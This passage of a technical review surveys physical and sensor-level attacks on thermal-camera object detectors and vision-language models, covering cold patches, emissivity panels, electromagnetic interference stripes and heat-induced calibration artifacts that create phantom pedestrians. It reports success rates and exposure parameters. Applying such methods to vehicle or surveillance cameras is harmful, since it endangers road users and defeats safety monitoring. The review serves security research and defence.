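Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, looked for a single pattern that would hide any pedestrian. Their universal physical patch attack uses a grid of cold blocks with curved edges, and the software leaves out some of the blocks. The software scores each candidate pattern on all the training images at once, with random distortions that imitate folds in clothing. A person then wears the finished pattern as cold patches at about 24 °C.

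In the physical test, the researchers took 232 images of people outdoors at seven distances from 4.8 to 8.4 metres and ran YOLOv3 on the images. They counted an attack as successful if the model's confidence in a person it would otherwise have detected fell below 0.5. The overall success rate was 92.59 percent. It was 100 percent up to 6 metres, then fell steadily to 85.29 percent at 8.4 metres.

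The optimised layout may matter less than these figures suggest. In simulation, the attack succeeded against YOLOv3 in 62.42 percent of cases, compared with 55.41 percent when a simple random search chose the layout. When the blocks were as bright as possible instead of dark, the rate was still 51.59 percent. Much of the effect may therefore come from breaking up the body's outline with any pattern of this kind. The physical test did not include a plain cold patch of the same size, which would have helped to check this.

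In simulation, patterns optimised separately for each model succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 89.91 percent of cases but against DETR in only 20.2 percent. The researchers suggest that DETR depends less on local outlines because it is a transformer, a type of model that relates every part of the image to every other part. On one dataset, training YOLOv3 on attacked images cut the attack's success rate from 86.21 percent to 28.16 percent, though the rate rose to 36.89 percent after the attacker optimised the pattern again.

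In 2026, researchers extended the attacks to infrared vision-language models, which label or describe thermal images and answer questions about them. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a cold patch to make one such model, OpenAI's CLIP, mislabel people in 94.33 percent of digital images and 71 to 74 percent of real ones. The digital patch also made other models' captions and answers less accurate. In *InfraQR*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) reduced CLIP's accuracy from 98.67 to 0.70 percent with a patch at the edge of the image that did not cover the object, though they tested it only in software.

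### Surfaces that can change their pattern

If a patch of foil or aerogel fails, someone has to make a new one. *AdvDisplay* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the patch with a panel of thermoelectric coolers, small plates that an electric current can either heat or cool. A sensor and a control loop hold each plate at a chosen temperature between 20 and 50 °C. The team took 1,000 thermal images of one plate as it warmed up and fitted a curve relating temperature to grey level. They too assumed that the camera's response would not change. YOLOv5 failed to detect a volunteer holding the panel 2 metres from the camera in 96.1 percent of frames.

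*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small voltage to change the emissivity, rather than the temperature, of each of 24 cells. The change of up to 0.32 makes a cell look 2 to 3 degrees warmer or colder. The pattern is meant to change with the background, because patterns that work well among vegetation work badly among buildings and vice versa.

So far, the switchable device has shown little advantage over a good fixed patch. The study's highest outdoor success rates, 91.18 percent in open country and 80.43 percent in the city, came from fixed patches of foil and tape, each designed for one setting. The switchable device reached 82.35 percent in open country and 56.25 percent in the city. A single foil patch not tailored to either setting did about as well, with 82.42 and 52.78 percent. Switching did help the device, since its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points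 in each setting when it used the wrong pattern.

### Why the patterns stay coarse

Thermal patterns cannot use the fine, colourful texture available to patterns for ordinary cameras, because a thermal image has only one channel and heat spreads. In Li and colleagues' panel, heat flows from warm plates to cool neighbours and blurs the borders between them, so the real pattern differs from the design. The team therefore added a penalty for large temperature differences between neighbouring plates. This more than halved the calculated heat flow but lowered the success rate in simulation from 59.6 to 56.7 percent. They also put insulation between the plates. Foil patterns keep sharper edges because they do not depend on temperature differences within the patch.

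A camera with low resolution can blur even a perfectly sharp pattern. The camera in the panel tests had only 160 by 120 pixels. If its 160 columns cover a 45-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 1 centimetre of the scene at 2 metres, and a 4-centimetre plate spans almost four pixels. At 5 metres, each pixel covers 2.6 centimetres and the plate spans about one and a half pixels, so neighbouring plates blur together. The measured success rate fell to about 42 percent at that distance.

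More detail can make a pattern less effective. In simulation, Chen and colleagues got their best results with a grid of 8 by 6 cells. A finer grid of 11 by 9 lowered the success rate by 18 percent because the software had more trouble finding a good solution. For the universal cold pattern, Hu and colleagues found that simple curved edges succeeded in 62.42 percent of cases and more complicated curves in 39 to 47 percent.

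### The camera's correction stays intact

In the model y = g·x + o, all the physical attacks change x, the radiation that reaches the pixel. They don't change the pixel's gain g, its offset o, or the camera's estimates of either. If a cold patch lowers the radiation at pixel B from 1,700 to 1,550 counts, the stored two-point correction outputs 1,550, the correct value, so the recognition model makes its mistake on an accurate image.

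When the person walks away, the pattern leaves the image too. If the camera uses scene-based correction and the person stands still for long enough, the heat pattern could burn in and stay in the image after they leave, but none of these studies tested for that.

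## 2022 to 2026: electromagnetic interference that adds stripes to images

Electromagnetic interference disturbs the electrical signal inside the camera without changing the scene. This makes it a sensor-level attack, which changes what the camera adds to or removes from the image it receives. Only one study, from 2022, appears to have tried it on a thermal sensor. The rest of the evidence comes from ordinary cameras, which have similar wiring but form images differently.

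### How wiring picks up a signal

A changing electromagnetic field produces a voltage in any wire it reaches, so every cable and circuit track in a camera acts as a weak antenna. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 papers on attacks that exploit this effect and the defences against them. They explain that manufacturers balance protection from interference against cost, size and performance, which leaves some parts of a circuit exposed.

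Interference can enter in three places. On the analogue tracks, it adds to a pixel's voltage before the camera converts that voltage to a number. On the digital data lines, it can flip bits. On the power cables, it can disturb the measured voltage, the reference voltage the camera compares it with, or the clock that times the measurement.

The review treats the measured voltage as a sum of the true voltage and whatever part of the outside signal gets through the wiring. In the notation used for two-point correction, a pixel then reports

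y = g·x + o + d

where d is the disturbance at the moment the camera reads the pixel. Unlike the offset o, d depends on the moment rather than the pixel, so any other pixel read at that moment would receive it too. The stored correction has no term for d. If interference adds 40 counts to pixel B's output, the camera multiplies them by B's correcting gain of 0.909 and leaves an error of about 36 counts in the image.

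### Why the disturbance forms stripes

*GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the stripes form in CCD cameras, an older type of visible-light camera still common in medicine, industry and surveillance. A CCD sensor sends out its pixel values one at a time, row by row. If a steady wave disturbs the signal, each pixel picks up the wave's value at the moment that pixel is sent, so the wave appears in the image from left to right and from top to bottom.

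The wave usually oscillates too fast for the camera to record accurately. Successive readings sample it at different points in its cycle, so together they trace a slower wave. This effect, called aliasing, can also make a spinning wheel seem to turn slowly on film. The slower wave determines the number and direction of the stripes.

If the slower wave repeats every 64 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide, each row holds exactly ten cycles, so the rows line up and the image has ten vertical stripes. If the wave repeats every 65 pixels, each row starts at a slightly different point in the cycle and the stripes lean. If it repeats every 12,800 pixels, or twenty rows, it brightens about ten rows and darkens the next ten, which gives horizontal bands. A sensor that reads a whole row at once would show only horizontal bands, because all the pixels in a row receive the same disturbance.

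In a single frame, such stripes can look like the natural ones caused by mismatched readout circuits. Unlike fixed-pattern noise, though, they move between frames unless the interference's timing matches the camera's, either by chance or because someone makes it match. The 512 rows hold 25.6 cycles of the twenty-row wave, so if the next frame follows immediately, it starts at a different point in the cycle and the bands move by eight rows.

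### The study on a thermal sensor

Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues published *Intentional electromagnetic interference attack against infrared thermal imaging sensor* in 2022. According to a second-hand description by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, the interference disrupted data transfer from the sensor, causing numerical errors and denial of service, in which the camera stopped delivering usable images. The 2026 review adds almost nothing because it describes the study and seven other camera papers only as a group.

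Neither description mentions stripes or how an object detector handled the faulty images. The study supports the claim that interference can disturb a thermal sensor's data, but these descriptions are not evidence that interference makes a detector miss pedestrians or detect ones that aren't there.

In a conference presentation of their 2026 work, Bhupathiraju and colleagues stated that vulnerabilities found in ordinary colour cameras do not extend to thermal ones, because thermal cameras detect different radiation, have different pixels and lenses, and calibrate periodically. These differences are a good reason to doubt that attacks with visible light would carry over. They are a weaker reason to doubt that interference would, since it enters through wiring that both kinds of camera have, and the 2022 study is a counterexample. The two kinds of camera do differ in how they turn the disturbed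 signal into an image, so each result from ordinary cameras needs checking on this point.

### Lost lines and purple bands

For years, owners of phones and small camera boards had reported purple bands across their pictures without knowing the cause. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) traced such bands to the digital link between the image sensor and the processor. They disturbed three parts of a small camera one at a time, shielding the other two, and the bands appeared only when they disturbed the link.

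The bands come from the way the processor handles errors. The sensor sends the image line by line. If a line arrives with too many errors, the processor discards it and writes the next line in its place, which moves the rest of the image up by one line. In a colour camera, lines with blue and green filters alternate with lines with green and red filters. After one lost line, the processor reads green values as red or blue, and everything below turns purple. A second lost line restores the order and ends the band. If many lines are lost, the bottom of the image keeps lines from the previous frame.

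Jiang and colleagues produced these bands in eight cameras, at distances of up to 30 centimetres. For the tests on recognition, they showed 100 driving scenes on a monitor, filmed them with three of the cameras and added one band to each image, varying its position and width. They counted an attack as successful if at least one object disappeared, appeared or changed its label. The average success rates were:

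| Object detector | Success rate |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% |

Objects disappeared from the model's output in 77.2 percent of cases, new ones appeared in 60.0 percent, and labels changed in 27.8 percent. In one image the model reported a person who was not there, and in another it labelled cars as a train. These rates show how easily a band disturbs a model, but they don't measure how much of the scene the model misses, because missing one distant car in a street scene with a dozen cars would count as a success. The attack did not target any particular object.

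The analogy with thermal cameras is weak here because most of the visible change is in colour. When the researchers photographed a colour chart, the swap did not change the grey patches. In a single-channel thermal image, a lost line would only shift the picture below it by one row.

Losing a line before non-uniformity correction could cause a different fault in a thermal camera. After the shift, the camera would apply its stored gains and offsets to the wrong pixels. If pixel B lies directly below the ideal pixel A and both receive 1,500 counts, B's uncorrected output of 1,680 would land in A's position. The stored correction there changes nothing, so the image would show 1,680 instead of 1,500. The same mismatch would affect every pixel below the lost line, bringing back much of the fixed-pattern noise that the camera normally removes, until the next intact frame. This follows from how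 the correction works, but it depends on how the camera treats damaged lines, and none of these studies reports it.

### Stripes through shared wiring

Interference can also reach a camera through the building's wiring. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) disturbed the ground wire, which connects a building's electrical devices for safety. The disturbance passes from the ground wire to the camera's analogue signal wire beside it. The camera's electronics measure only the difference between the two wires, so a disturbance that shifted both equally would cancel out. Real circuits are never perfectly symmetrical, so part of the disturbance remains and adds stripes to the video.

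The researchers tested eight surveillance cameras on a separate test network while a person walked into the room. YOLOv8 missed the person in every frame from six of the cameras, and in 93.1 and 75.5 percent of frames from the other two. Facenet, the face detection model, failed in 59.7 to 99.0 percent of frames, depending on the camera. Both models failed least often with the same camera, which has adaptive noise reduction. This made strong stripes harder to produce, but faint ones were often enough to hide the person.

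This effect is closer to a thermal camera's natural stripes than the purple bands are, because the interference changes brightness and doesn't depend on colour filters. It also worked over 15 metres of wiring. However, these cameras send analogue video to a recorder over a long cable, where interference can act on it. A vehicle camera that digitises its signal inside a small housing has a much shorter analogue path and doesn't share a ground wire with a neighbouring house.

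### From stripes to whole pictures

Earlier work on CCD cameras had produced clearly visible changes only in the dark. Ren and colleagues varied the strength of the interference during readout to add recognisable pictures to images taken in normal light. They could darken parts of an image as well as brighten them, because the interference adds to the pixel's signal in one half of its cycle and subtracts from it in the other. All 15 cameras they tested were vulnerable. The altered images caused recognition systems to report road objects, forest fires and signs of cancer that were not there, and a code reader to accept a false QR code.

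The effect was stronger on cameras with an analogue output. On the nine analogue cameras, the greatest brightening ranged from 114 to 156 grey levels out of 255, compared with 41 to 103 on the six digital ones. The researchers suspect that the long analogue signal path acts as the antenna, which would explain the difference. They ran the case studies in a shielded room, with the source 7 centimetres from a camera that was filming a monitor.

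Some of the stripes were coloured because, at certain settings, the disturbance changes sign from one pixel to the next. Along a row, it then brightens the red pixels and darkens the green ones, or the reverse. In a thermal camera that reads its pixels one by one, the same disturbance would make neighbouring columns alternately lighter and darker, which in a still image would closely resemble a mismatch between column circuits.

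Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, report another colour effect, on CMOS sensors, the type in most consumer cameras. As in *GhostShot*, the interference acts on the analogue side of the sensor. The processor's usual integrity checks don't detect it because they test whether the data arrived as sent, and the data was already wrong when it was sent. The purple bands, by contrast, appear when a check detects an error and discards the line. Thermal cameras also have an analogue stage where interference could enter, but the rainbow colours have no counterpart in a single-channel image.

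### Distance and control

In most of the attacks in the 2026 review, the attacker needed access to the device or had to be close to it. Jiang and colleagues found that few researchers had verified the frequent suggestion that stronger equipment would extend the range. They also note that the result depends heavily on the distance, angle and position of the source, so precise attacks work mostly on stationary targets. For nearly all of the precise attacks, researchers also assumed that the attacker could watch the sensor's output while adjusting the signal.

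These limits matter less for an attack that only spoils the image, since any strong disturbance will do that. But they make it hard to add the shape of a pedestrian to the image from a moving car's camera, and the review describes vehicles as difficult targets for this reason. The review covers attacks more fully than protection, because few researchers have built and tested the shielding and other defences they propose.

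### Whether the correction could learn the stripes

The interference comes from outside the pixels, and in all these experiments it degrades the image only while the source is active. It would become fixed-pattern noise in the full sense only if the camera incorrectly stored it in the offset map as sensor error.

Scene-based correction could in principle mistake a stripe caused by interference for fixed-pattern noise. Camera motion, which normally prevents burn-in, would not protect against a stripe that stays in the same pixels. With constant-statistics correction and an update weight of 0.01, a stripe of 50 counts that lasted 100 updates would leave an error of about 32 counts. Once the interference stopped, a stripe of opposite brightness would appear, then fade as the camera kept updating.

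Stripes that move from frame to frame would mostly average out. The bands in the example above shift by eight rows each frame and return to their starting position after five frames, over which they cancel completely. A lasting imprint would therefore require stationary stripes. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang and colleagues kept their purple bands steady over successive frames, but the bands came from lost lines in a colour camera, and the interference source was close to it.

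A shutter blocks heat from the scene but not interference in the wiring, so any interference left after averaging during a flat-field correction would enter the offset map, as random noise does.

No published experiment appears to have tested either possibility on a thermal camera. Bhupathiraju and colleagues write that earlier attacks on thermal cameras, including the 2022 interference study, overlooked weaknesses in the imaging process, which includes the correction. In their own experiments on the correction, they used heat.

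## 2024 to 2026: what fixed-pattern noise alone does to recognition

Fixed-pattern noise makes recognition models less accurate even when nobody causes it on purpose, so researchers have to compare the harm from an attack with this baseline. Few have measured the baseline, because most work on thermal object detection starts from images that the camera has already corrected.

### Pedestrian detection before and after correction

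Karam, Matias and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the image correction pipeline for pedestrian detection in the thermal-infrared domain*, could use raw images because two of the team worked at Lynred, a French maker of infrared sensors. They took 5,944 raw street images from the Grenoble area and corrected the whole set in several ways. For each version they trained a new YOLOv4-Tiny, a small and fast YOLO model, and tested it on images with the same correction. Pedestrians were the only class, so mAP@50 here is simply the average precision for pedestrians:

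| Correction | mAP@50 |
|---|---|
| None (raw images) | 0.06 |
| "Shutter": factory references at one ambient temperature | 0.43 |
| "Shutterless": factory references at two ambient temperatures | 0.47 |
| Lynred's own correction, calibrated to the recording conditions | 0.52 |

The shutter version uses two-point correction from a single factory calibration at 25 °C. The shutterless version adds a reference at another ambient temperature, so the correction can adjust as the sensor warms. It doesn't estimate errors from the scene, so a stationary object cannot burn into the correction.

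The very low raw score may be partly due to how the team scaled the raw frames, which the paper does not report. The raw values occupy only about a thousand levels of a 16-bit scale, and simple ways of stretching them gave poor results even after correction. The drop from 0.52 to 0.43, about a sixth, is a better guide to the effect of ordinary leftover noise, though the equalization may also have differed.

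All these models were trained on images containing the leftover noise. Another of the team's tests suggests that scores can fall much further when the training images differ from those in use. The team varied the ambient temperature of the factory references from 10 to 50 °C. On the Grenoble images, where training and test images had the same correction error, the score changed by only a few hundredths up to 35 °C. On driving images published by FLIR, which were already corrected and stayed the same throughout, the score fell by more than 0.3 between 20 and 35 °C. Karam and colleagues attribute this to the weather in which each collection was recorded. A more direct explanation is that the correction error affected only the training images, so the model was trained on faulty images but tested on clean ones. A camera whose correction suddenly fails creates the opposite mismatch, because a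 model trained on clean images then receives faulty ones.

Removing leftover stripes raised the shutter version's scores by 0.01 to 0.03. Spatial denoising, which smooths each frame, made the images look better to people but lowered the scores. Even in the most favourable combination with other steps, it lowered them by about 0.02 on the Grenoble images, 0.12 on FLIR's and 0.19 on a third collection. The researchers explain that smoothing blurs small, distant pedestrians into the background. The larger losses are again on test images that had not gone through the same processing as the training images.

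### Smooth shading and missed drones

Heat from the lens and housing adds shading that changes gradually across the image, so it hardly affects the difference between a small object and its immediate surroundings. The harm comes during equalization, when the camera's raw counts are converted to grey levels. Suppose a drone is 50 counts warmer than the sky in a scene that spans 200 counts. Stretching that range evenly over 256 grey levels makes the drone about 64 levels brighter than the sky. If shading adds another 200 counts to the range, the difference shrinks to 32 levels.

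Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection-Friendly Nonuniformity Correction*, studied how this affects the detection of drones between 50 metres and 2 kilometres away. Their system, UniCD, treats the recorded image as the clean image plus a smooth surface B, which depends on the position (x, y) in the frame:

B(x, y) = a₁ + a₂x + a₃y + a₄x² + a₅xy + a₆y² + a₇x³ + a₈x²y + a₉xy² + a₁₀y³

A small neural network estimates the ten coefficients from a half-size copy of the image, and the system subtracts the resulting surface. Estimating ten numbers is much easier than estimating a separate correction for each of the 327,680 pixels.

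The researchers first trained this network alone, on clean images to which they had added shading with known coefficients. They then connected it to the detection model and trained the two together. This joint training penalised missed or misplaced drones, as well as differences between the features that the detection model extracted from the corrected image and from the clean original. The correction network therefore learned to restore the features that the detection model uses, even if this made the picture somewhat worse.

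In a comparison with the same components, the share of drones found (recall) was:

| Method | Synthetic shading | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Detection without correction | 0.694 | 0.887 |
| Correction first, trained separately | 0.793 | 0.812 |
| UniCD, trained together | 0.822 | 0.901 |

On the real images, correcting the images before detection gave worse results than leaving them uncorrected. UniCD avoided this loss but gained only 0.014 over detection without correction. Its gain was larger on synthetic images because the researchers generated the shading with the same kind of formula that the network fits. The real shading in their collection was also milder.

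Improving the images again did not improve detection. On the synthetic images, separate correction left about a quarter of the squared pixel error that UniCD left, but the model found fewer drones. Older correction methods did even worse. One lowered the recall of DAGNet, another drone detection model, from 0.871 to 0.699 on the real images.

A surface with ten coefficients varies too smoothly across the frame to follow the outline of a person, so this kind of correction would leave a human-shaped error in the offset map almost unchanged.

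### Removing stripes with a trained network

Networks that remove stripes rely on a different regularity. The pixels in a column usually all share an amplifier, and *ASCNet* (Yuan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is designed around this. The network calculates the average and maximum of its internal features along each column and uses them to weight the whole column. It also uses the wider image to distinguish a stripe from a real vertical edge, such as a lamp post. It then estimates the noise and uses the estimate to correct the image. During training, the researchers add artificial stripes to clean images and adjust the network until the corrected images are as close as possible to the originals.

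Everything the network learns about noise therefore comes from the artificial stripes. In a common recipe, which Yang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *DestripeCycleGAN*, also use, the software draws random coefficients for each column and applies them to every pixel in it. In its simplest form, a pixel with clean value c in column j becomes

c + a₀(j) + a₁(j)·c

where a₀ and a₁ act like errors in offset and gain. The full recipe has two more terms, so that the stripes can vary with brightness in a less regular way. Yang and colleagues' method can also train on real striped images that have no clean counterpart. It does so by comparing the differences between vertically neighbouring pixels before and after processing, since a stripe should leave these differences unchanged.

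Such networks work very well on noise that fits the assumptions. Yuan and colleagues reduced the squared pixel error about 35-fold on one set of cloud images with random stripes. Their simulated tests covered stripes with two random distributions, repeating stripes, and stripes mixed with random grain, but no patterns shaped like objects. They also tested real striped images from several cameras.

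Suppose an image has 512 rows, and the offset map makes a human-shaped patch 200 counts too cold. If the patch is 100 rows tall, the average of a column through it falls by only 200 × 100 / 512, or 39 counts. A correction that restored the column average would leave the patch 161 counts too cold and make the rest of the column 39 counts too warm. A trained network is unlikely to make this mistake, but it would probably preserve the patch as part of the scene, because the patch has top and bottom edges, which stripes never have.

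### What robustness tests and image collections contain

Standard robustness tests could show how detection models cope with sensor noise, if they included it. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, published two such tests for thermal images, LLVIP-C with surveillance images and FLIR-C with driving images. They damage existing images in 14 ways:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
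- defocus, motion and zoom blur;
- snow, frost and fog;
- changes in brightness and contrast;
- elastic distortion, coarse pixels and JPEG compression.

Nothing on this list imitates stripes, smooth shading or drift. Medeiros and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not cover hardware-specific noise.

Gaussian noise, an independent random error in each pixel, comes closest to the fine grain from manufacturing. The two look alike in a single frame, and these models process one frame at a time. A Faster R-CNN model fine-tuned on thermal images scored 0.94 on the undamaged surveillance images and 0.67 with the strongest Gaussian noise. On the driving images, even the second-weakest of five noise levels reduced its score from 0.78 to 0.28.

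A camera with a working correction would probably lose much less, because the tests add noise to finished 8-bit images, whereas a real camera removes most of the fixed pattern before equalization. The results for contrast may be more relevant, since shading reduces contrast. At the strongest setting on the surveillance images, the fine-tuned model's score fell to zero, while the same model without thermal training scored 0.47.

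This comparison suggests that fine-tuning on thermal images can make a model fragile. To counter this, Medeiros and colleagues average the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model, which was trained only on colour photographs. On the surveillance images, this raised the mean score over all 14 kinds of damage from 0.56 to 0.75, but the score at low contrast rose only to 0.11.

Real sensor artifacts appear unevenly in training data. Lenhard and colleagues examined nine public collections of infrared drone footage and listed fixed-pattern noise as a visible fault of one, IRDST-real, and general image noise as a fault of another. In a third, CST Anti-UAV, the video pauses briefly for a flat-field correction and shows less fixed-pattern noise afterward. Other collections have reflections inside the lens, dark corners, or trails that slow-reacting microbolometers leave behind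 moving objects.

Publishers seldom document any of this. Only five of the nine collections even state which infrared band the camera used. A developer therefore cannot easily choose training images that show the intended camera's faults.

Detection can depend a lot on the camera. An InfraTec camera and a FLIR camera filmed the same drone flights from different positions. On the FLIR images, a model trained on InfraTec images scored 0.614, almost as high as the 0.625 for a model trained on FLIR images. On the InfraTec images, the FLIR-trained model scored only 0.459, compared with 0.690 for the InfraTec-trained model. These scores count a box as correct at an overlap of a quarter, not a half. The cameras also differed in resolution, optics and processing, so the gap doesn't show how much fixed-pattern noise contributed. Lenhard and colleagues left IRDST-real out of their detection tests because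 it isn't specific to drones.

### Stripes and drift at high strength

*AirflowAttack* (July 2026) contains the most direct comparison between sensor noise and an optimised attack. Su, Han and colleagues optimised a pattern that resembles warm air currents and misleads vision-language models when software adds it to an infrared aerial image. They also tested several unoptimised patterns, including imitations of sensor stripes and sensor drift.

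Su and colleagues allowed every pattern to change a pixel by up to ε = 100 of 255 grey levels. If x is the original grey level, the striped image is

x + 0.85·ε·S

where S is a random pattern made of three parts column stripes and one part row stripes, scaled so that its peak is 1. The strongest stripe therefore changes the image by 85 grey levels. For drift, the image becomes

x·(1 + 0.18·F) + 0.35·ε·F

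where F is a random field that varies smoothly across the frame. It acts as a gain error and an offset error at once. Where F is 1, a pixel at grey level 128 rises to 128 × 1.18 + 35, or about 186.

These changes are far stronger than the leftover noise in a normally working camera. For instance, Pixel B's drift of 13.6 counts came to three or four grey levels in an ordinary street scene and 17 in fog.

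Su and colleagues first applied the patterns to 9,720 images and asked five versions of CLIP to choose a scene label, such as beach or harbour. An attack succeeded if the label changed. They then gave 1,000 images to six other vision-language models and measured how often these named the scene correctly. The averages over the models were:

| Pattern | CLIP labels changed | Correct scene, six other models | Average change per pixel |
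|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.4% | – |
| Sensor stripes | 37.0% | 19.4% | 19 grey levels |
| Sensor drift | 27.7% | 19.8% | 19 grey levels |
| Optimised airflow pattern | 48.5% | 18.1% | 4 grey levels |

Strong stripes and drift lowered the six other models' accuracy by most of the amount that the optimised pattern did. On Qwen2.5-VL, stripes were slightly more harmful than the optimised pattern, reducing correct answers from 35.2 to 20.9 percent, while the optimised pattern reduced them to 21.8 percent. When the models had to list the objects in the image, stripes and the optimised pattern had similarly small harmful effects on average.

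The optimised pattern's main advantage is that it is much fainter. All the patterns had the same upper limit, but stripes and drift changed the average pixel more than four times as much. Optimisation here adds little to an attack meant only to cause wrong answers, but it helps a lot if the image must also look normal.

Su and colleagues report that the airflow pattern made two of the models describe more of the expected infrared features, as if the added texture were real heat. Qwen2.5-VL's score on this task rose from 86.6 to 94.4 percent. Stripes and drift raised it almost as much, to 93.9 and 94.1 percent, so the effect has little to do with the airflow design.

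These results are weaker evidence about vehicle cameras than the table might suggest. The attack exists only in software, and the images are aerial views that the paper's appendix describes as "infrared-style", so it is unclear how many came from a thermal camera. The attack also counts as successful when it changes a CLIP label that was already wrong. The models named the scene correctly in only a quarter of the unaltered images, so they had little accuracy to lose. Su and colleagues cite two earlier works as attacks that use sensor non-uniformity and fixed-pattern noise, but both titles describe methods for removing such noise.

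### Random noise and noise shaped like an object

An error of a given size in counts can be harmless or misleading, depending on how it is arranged. For example, four kinds of error, each with a typical size of 20 counts, could affect a region 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, about the size of a nearby pedestrian.

Random grain differs from pixel to pixel, so it mostly cancels out when averaged over the region's 4,000 pixels, leaving a typical error of 20 / √4,000, or 0.3 counts. Column stripes cancel less because the region contains only 40 independent columns, which leaves about 20 / √40, or 3 counts. The stripes also continue above and below the region, so they don't form a head or feet. Smooth shading can shift the whole region by 20 counts, but it shifts the surroundings almost equally and produces no outline. An error in the shape of a person keeps its full 20 counts inside the outline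 and drops to zero outside it, as a real person's heat would.

A detection model does more than take averages, but it does combine information from many neighbouring pixels, so the comparison gives a fair idea of the difference. It also explains why ordinary noise mainly hides large objects and seldom creates them. None of the usual causes of such noise (manufacturing differences, shared circuits and heat from the housing) is likely to produce a human outline, whereas burn-in copies its outline from the scene. The human-shaped calibration artifacts that researchers produced in 2026 also have this kind of outline.

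The drone experiments fit this account only partly. In Fang and colleagues' test without correction, their own model missed 31 percent of the drones under synthetic shading, but 99.8 percent of its reports were correct, so the shading hid drones but created almost no false detections. But in a separate test of MSHNet, a model for very small targets, only 28 percent of reports were correct before the shading was removed, compared with 78 percent afterwards.

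Noise can imitate small targets more easily than large ones. A distant drone may cover only 9 pixels, and averaging over those pixels reduces random grain of 20 counts only to about 7 counts. A few neighbouring pixels that happen to be off in the same direction can look like a faint drone, even without an attacker. A pedestrian can cover thousands of pixels, and it is practically impossible for random grain to form a shape that large by chance, so a clear human shape in the fixed pattern needs another cause.

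## 2026: heat exposure that corrupts the camera's calibration

A hot object can be that other cause. Bhupathiraju and colleagues exposed three thermal cameras to heat with a human outline around the time the cameras recalibrated themselves. After the heat source had gone, a dark human shape appeared in the image, and object detectors reported a pedestrian there. This kind of false shape, a calibration artifact, stays in the same pixels until the camera recalibrates, so it travels with the vehicle. (The same paper describes attacks through equalization and lens ghosts.)

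The experiments give good evidence that the shape appears and misleads detection models, but weaker evidence of how it forms. The paper attributes the shape to scene-based correction. However, at least two of the three cameras probably recalibrate with a shutter, and slow recovery of the heated pixels could produce the same shape.

### The attacker and the cameras

The attacker wants a vehicle to brake or stop for a pedestrian who isn't there. They know how the camera processes images and how often it recalibrates, either from manuals or from tests on a similar camera. They have no access to the camera's hardware or software, or to the detection model, and control only a heat source in the camera's view. In the paper's example, the vehicle is waiting in traffic, so the source stays on the same pixels for a while. People nearby would not notice the radiation, because long-wave infrared is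 invisible.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues chose the FLIR Boson camera for cars, the InfiRay T2S for robots and the XK-C130 for drones. In every test the heat came from a small commercial heater that reaches at most 240 °C.

### A shape that darkens after the heat has gone

In the laboratory, the team exposed the T2S to the heater for 10, 20 or 30 seconds before a calibration. They then blocked the heat and recorded the image for two minutes, until the next calibration. The shape was faint at first and darkened for about half a minute. Longer exposures made it darker. Below 60 °C the heater left no measurable mark. Between 60 and 100 °C the darkening increased in proportion to the temperature, and above 100 °C it increased faster.

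The team fitted a weighted moving average to this behaviour:

I_t = ω·I_new + (1 − ω)·I_(t−1)

Here I_t is the pixel's value after update t, I_new is the value from the new image, and ω is a weight. The formula has the same form as the running mean in constant-statistics correction, so after n updates (1 − ω)^n of the gap to the final value is left. To find when only 0.1 percent is left, one solves (1 − ω)^n = 0.001, which gives

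n = ln(0.001) / ln(1 − ω)

With a weight of 0.2, n is −6.908 / −0.223, or about 31 updates. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report a weight of about 0.2 for the T2S and a time of 30.9 seconds, so the two figures agree if the camera makes one update a second. For the other cameras the paper gives only the times. At the same update rate, they imply these weights:

| Camera | Time until 0.1% of the gap is left | Implied weight | Time constant |
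|---|---|---|---|
| T2S | 30.9 s | 0.20 | 4.5 s |
| XK-C130 | 41 s | 0.155 | 5.9 s |
| Boson | 168 s | 0.04 | 24.3 s |

The time constant is the time the gap takes to shrink to 37 percent of its initial size. It describes the camera better than the weight does, because the weight depends on the update rate, which only the manufacturer knows. For the T2S, a weight of 0.009 at 25 updates a second would produce the same curve as a weight of 0.2 at one update a second.

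The times in the table probably come from the fitted curves rather than direct observation. When a shape 40 grey levels deep has 0.1 percent of its darkening left, the remaining change is 0.04 grey levels, which an 8-bit image cannot show. The agreement between 31 updates and 30.9 seconds therefore doesn't independently confirm the model. The team observed that the shape darkens quickly at first and then levels off, which takes several times longer on the Boson than on the other two cameras.

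### False pedestrians in simulated images

The team simulated the effect on 3,749 thermal street images published by FLIR. They darkened a human-shaped area in each image by amounts they had measured in the laboratory, then ran three detection models on the results. The attack's best success rates were 93.9 percent against YOLOv5, 91.3 percent against YOLOv8 and 100 percent against Faster R-CNN.

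The rates depended on three properties of the shape:

- **Size.** The models responded most often when the shape was about as tall as the pedestrians they had learned from, whose average height in the training images was 118 pixels. Larger and smaller shapes did worse.
- **Pose.** A figure crossing the road worked better than one running or facing the camera. The team suggests that its separate arms and legs make the outline easier to recognise.
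- **Contrast.** At a favourable size, a crossing figure 40 grey levels darker than the background deceived each model in at least 80 percent of images.

In a scene that spans 1,000 counts, 40 grey levels correspond to an error of about 156 counts. The shape therefore requires an error more than ten times pixel B's ordinary drift of 13.6 counts in the earlier example. On the Tau 2 that Wolf and colleagues tested, 156 counts would correspond to a little over 4 °C.

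Dark figures mislead the models even though people usually look brighter than their surroundings in a thermal image at night. The models evidently rely more on the outline than on whether it is warm or cold. The paper reports no detection rate for a plain round patch of the same size and darkness, which would have been a useful control.

### Adding a visible-light camera

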